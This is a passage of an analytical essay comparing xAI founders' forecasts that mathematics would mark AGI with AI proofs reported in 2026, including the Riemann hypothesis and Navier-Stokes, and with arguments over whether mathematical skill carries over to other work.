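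This argument, whoever made it, differs from Szegedy's. Szegedy valued mathematics because it reaches into many other subjects. Here, mathematics is a good place to begin because mistakes are easy to catch, but the skill still has to be carried over to other subjects. That is difficult because mistakes are harder to catch in fuzzier areas. As a substitute, the same founder suggested that a model could learn to verify facts from Community Notes, a Twitter feature in which users add corrections to misleading posts, but wasn't sure the notes would be enough. They are a much weaker check than mathematics provides, since users can agree on a correction that is wrong.

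### Musk's threshold and dates

Elon Musk was the only founder at the launch to give a test for AGI. He said nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and asked, "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution? I don't see it." The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers and was still unsolved in 2023.

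Musk argued that humans have solved many fundamental questions, so a computer that can't solve even one is not as good as humans. This compares one machine with all of humanity. Hardly any individual has solved such a question, and a machine that failed Musk's test could still do the work of most scientists. Passing wouldn't show that a machine is as good as humans either, because it might be brilliant at proofs and poor at everything else. Musk seems to have allowed for this, since he called the test "one key threshold".

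Musk's test requires a single very deep result, while Szegedy's requires competence across nearly all of mathematics, so a machine could pass either test and fail the other.

Musk gave the date separately, while talking about regulation. He said Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for long-range technology forecasts, had predicted AGI for 2029, and that his own guess was roughly the same. xAI's summary of the event gives the margin as "give or take a year". Musk didn't explain the date or connect it to progress in mathematics.

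Musk said that developers would eventually run out of human-made data, and that an AI would then have to generate its own material and judge how good it was, much as AlphaZero had learned from its own games. Wu's research uses a similar loop. But Musk didn't mention any of the differences Szegedy had described between mathematics and games, and an AI can't reliably judge its own work in a subject that has neither a winner nor a proof checker.

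At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, Musk said he expected Grok to find useful new technologies within about a year and thought it very likely to find new physics within two, by mid-2027. Neither forecast is about AGI or mathematics. New physics could meet his 2023 threshold if it answered a fundamental question, and the threshold would then be met about two years before his AGI date. But he didn't say how important the discovery would have to be, and a minor new effect in some material would also be new physics.

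### Ba's farewell post

Jimmy Ba told the launch audience that his long-term ambition was to build general-purpose problem-solving machines that would help humanity with its hardest problems. He gave no timetable then, but he did in his farewell post of 10 February 2026.

Ba described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. According to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), he then predicted that loops of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, would "likely go live" within twelve months. In the same post, quoted in Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026), Ba thanked Musk and the team, wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", and said 2026 would likely be the "most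 consequential" year for the future of the species.

This is a striking forecast from somebody who, Nolan reports, had led research and safety at the company, but it is hard to test because "go live" is ambiguous. A loop could go live when a model first helps to tune its successor's training while people make all the important decisions, which would be a modest step. Or it could go live only when AI systems do the research alone, which might lead quickly to superintelligence. Ba's wording suggests a beginning rather than a finished result. The quoted parts of the post do not mention mathematics.

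### Where Wu agrees with Szegedy and where Wu commits to less

Wu's claims are much closer to Szegedy's than to Musk's or Ba's. Wu and Szegedy both saw a proof checker as the way to train a model beyond what it could learn by imitating text, and both tied "understanding" to sound reasoning rather than fluent language.

Szegedy wrote that mastery of mathematics would demonstrate AGI, a conclusion that does not appear in Wu's remarks. Wu talked about mathematics as a goal in its own right. He may well have agreed with Szegedy, since he joined a company whose declared purpose was to build AGI, and the 2022 paper they wrote together expressed hope for human-level proofs. But hoping for such proofs is a much weaker claim than saying they would amount to general intelligence.

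The two also differ on dates. Szegedy put a year on his forecast in writing and later moved it forward, so others can check it. Wu's only forecast with a time limit is the second-hand one in Scientific American, which Drösser attributed to both men.

Szegedy's public date of 2026 falls in the middle of the period in which that forecast would expire, so he may have been repeating his own forecast while Wu agreed, or at least didn't object. The account is therefore good evidence of what Szegedy thought, but weaker evidence that Wu would have chosen the same date.

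## How the claims compare with what AI has done in mathematics

When Wu said in July 2023 that "we're not far from our dream", his best evidence was a model that had beaten the average student on a school exam. Two years later, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best high-school students. Google DeepMind and OpenAI won gold medals, according to Boston Review. Few mathematicians had expected such good results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But olympiad problems already have known answers, so the medals didn't show that AI could do research.

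Research results followed within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first "somewhat famous" problem that a language model had resolved. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", a judgement that held for about a month.

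### Four proofs from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI wrote out its results in full in the proof language Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted. How much the proof relied on human work is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

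On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. The proof has a Lean certificate, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a summary of Quanta Magazine's coverage (Torres 2026, *No. 035*), so people probably gave little direction.

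The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns focusing waves. It implies that a very sharp focus lasts only very briefly, so the waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment. Mathematicians had already proved it in two dimensions. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day, according to a Chinese news report (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). OpenAI then asked outside experts how to release the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

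On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

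A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Experts had also vetted Mathlib's statement, which matters because a proof checker can't detect a mistranslated problem, as Wu and Szegedy's 2022 experiment had shown. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

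All four proofs came from OpenAI's models or from Claude. No comparable result from xAI's models is known. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), whereas Grok 4 scored 44.4% in July 2025. Grok 4's result probably came from its most favourable set-up, so different testing conditions are unlikely to explain the gap.

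### Which forecasts came true

Wu's prediction of "not far" has held up. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about as difficult as mathematical problems get, was solved forty months after he spoke. Tackling problems "with" AI could have meant that a machine would work alone or that it would assist a mathematician, but the distinction no longer matters because there were examples of both by November.

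Wu's phrase could hardly have been proved wrong, though, because he gave no date, and he deserves less credit than someone who names a year. But the remark did have some content, since plenty of well-informed people expected a much longer wait, and someone with that expectation in 2023 would have called the dream distant. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

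It is less clear whether Wu was right about the method, which was to have proof checkers mark a model's attempts during training. Proof checkers have become essential for confirming finished proofs, but the companies reveal little about how they train their models. After the 2025 olympiad, Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, wrote in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that formal proof probably hadn't driven the models' results there. He guessed that training still relied heavily on known answers, as STaR had.

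Drösser attributed a forecast of two to three years to Wu and Szegedy, but only second-hand. It either missed by a few months or came true early, depending on when the conversation took place. Tao rejected the forecast and doubted that AI could break hard conjectures into easier pieces better than people can. The October proofs are strong evidence that it now can, at least on some problems where people had failed.

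Szegedy's date of 2026 was also right for solving stated problems, with about six weeks to spare. In his 2019 draft he had asked for ability across most established fields, and the results span fluid equations, computational complexity, the analysis of waves and number theory. On 26 October OpenAI published a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how slow certain computations must be, on which hundreds of papers had relied. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

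Companies mostly publish their successes, so outsiders don't know how often the same systems fail. And because the Riemann proof had Alpöge's guidance, it doesn't show what a machine can do alone. Neither caveat changes the conclusion, since human experts had worked on these problems for years or decades without solving them, and most of the October results needed only one prompt.

People had posed all four problems, so the proofs are little evidence of whether machines can choose good questions, which Szegedy expected people to keep doing. Greg Yang's hope for an AI that creates new mathematics is partly fulfilled. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the conjecture's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of encoding information. So a model can invent new mathematical objects when a proof requires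 them, though this is different from deciding what is worth studying.

Musk's Riemann condition is met, but he offered it as necessary for AGI, not sufficient, so the proof doesn't establish that AGI has arrived. If Alpöge's help to Claude disqualifies that proof, Navier–Stokes would probably meet the condition instead, because Musk asked for only one fundamental question. His guess of 2029 for AGI remains open, as does his forecast that Grok would very likely find new physics by mid-2027. The nearest result to new physics so far is a proof OpenAI published in October that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks, is mathematically sound. But the theory is fifty years old, and physicists are still reviewing the proof.

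### Whether mathematical skill carries over

People outside xAI had also treated mathematics as a milestone. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He criticises colleagues who set such a test and then discount it once a machine passes. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Williams, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

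Aaronson's complaint is fair, but this milestone is worth reconsidering. It was natural to assume that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also do a great many other things, as a person able to prove it could. The way machines became good at mathematics makes that assumption doubtful.

Hilton's argument starts from the fact that a computer can easily check mathematics. In other areas where automatic checking is easy, such as board games, superhuman AI took relatively little research. He thought that, besides scale, mathematics needed only a supply of varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty and reliable translation from ordinary language into formal language. Wu and Szegedy had worked on such translation in 2022.

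Most paid work has no such check. It may take a year to find out whether a business plan was good, and people may disagree even then. Hilton expected some skill to carry over from mathematics and programming to this kind of work. Where it didn't, developers would have to collect slow and expensive feedback from the real world, and he thought a lag of two to five years or more was plausible. He also made a rough calculation from AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world output. Even if that share grew tenfold every four years, it would be only about 1% by 2033.

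Hilton expected "vastly superhuman" mathematics in four to eight years, by which he meant a machine that could prove or disprove within a couple of hours anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years. Nobody has shown that degree of reliability, but the autumn's proofs came much sooner than his forecast suggested. That could mean the lag will be longer than he thought, because progress in mathematics came early, or that he underestimated AI progress in general.

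The founders' case for transfer is strongest in programming. A reply to Hilton's essay cites the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that lets a proof be read as a program and its theorem as a description of what the program does. On this view, a superhuman mathematician is almost by definition a superhuman programmer. The argument is close to Szegedy's and has the same weakness, because the hard part of writing much software is finding out what the users want.

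Evidence from AI research itself is harder to dismiss. The evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Jimmy Ba's forecast of self-improving AI had already come true, at least on a modest reading.

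However, METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, on which Hilton also expected fast progress. Because programs can be tested and experiments scored, the same training method could have improved mathematics and programming separately, without any skill passing from one to the other. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organizations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. For example, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

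The disagreement is now about whether progress on checkable tasks can close the gap by itself. Another reply to Hilton argued that cheap superhuman performance on such tasks would greatly speed up AI research, which would then produce systems that are better at everything else. If so, progress in mathematics would be an early sign of AGI even though mathematical skill doesn't carry over directly to other tasks. Hilton deliberately left this feedback loop out of his forecast, so the forecast isn't evidence against it. METR's finding suggests that the first step is happening. The second step is much less certain, because faster research would still need slow feedback from the real world.

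Five days after the Riemann proof, Aaronson wrote that the week felt like the beginning of an AI singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress. He hoped it would be limited to "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems" (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). So far the evidence fits that hope fairly well. The proofs are very good evidence of machine ability wherever a computer can check the answer, but weak evidence of AGI.

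### The Boston Review criticism

Michael Harris, the mathematician who had asked which humans Szegedy meant by "human level", criticized the industry's predictions in a Boston Review essay in June 2026. He pointed out that such predictions have a poor record. In the late 1950s, the AI pioneers Newell and Simon predicted that computers would match people in mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade, but chess took until 1997.

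Harris also criticized an argument circulating among mathematicians that because AI solved Go, and Go and mathematics are both games, AI will solve mathematics. The conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of one game need not be true of another. The later results show that the industry's prediction was right for stated problems, but they don't make this argument valid. Szegedy's argument was better than the one Harris criticized, since he had listed the ways in which mathematics is harder than Go.

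Harris also questioned the claim that these systems work by themselves. DeepMind had presented a proof by its system Aletheia as completely autonomous, and Harris asked how much of that autonomy came from the paid experts who help to train such models. OpenAI's single-prompt proofs are a partial answer, because they suggest that nobody needed to steer the model while it worked, but they don't show how much expert labour went into training it.

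Harris thought companies wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis to attract attention and investment. He argued that computers had already confirmed it far enough for any commercial purpose, but that mathematicians want to know *why* it is true. He said many of his colleagues dreaded a million-line proof that would mark the defeat of human understanding. The actual proof is seventeen times as long, and Alpöge released no readable paper with it. Rubinstein has since used AI models to help write a 265-page draft guide, but it reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

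Harris had also asked how anyone would know that a formal proof expresses the same understanding as the written one. Torres lists a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked the formal proof, but someone who studies the written proof may be learning a different argument.

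De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, AI has not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value, but Szegedy's date and the forecast he shared with Wu were about finding valid proofs, so it doesn't affect the verdict on either.

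Understanding may still come later, and AI may help. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it unaided. She asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two of the paper's central claims clearly, and it did so by combining remarks scattered throughout the text.
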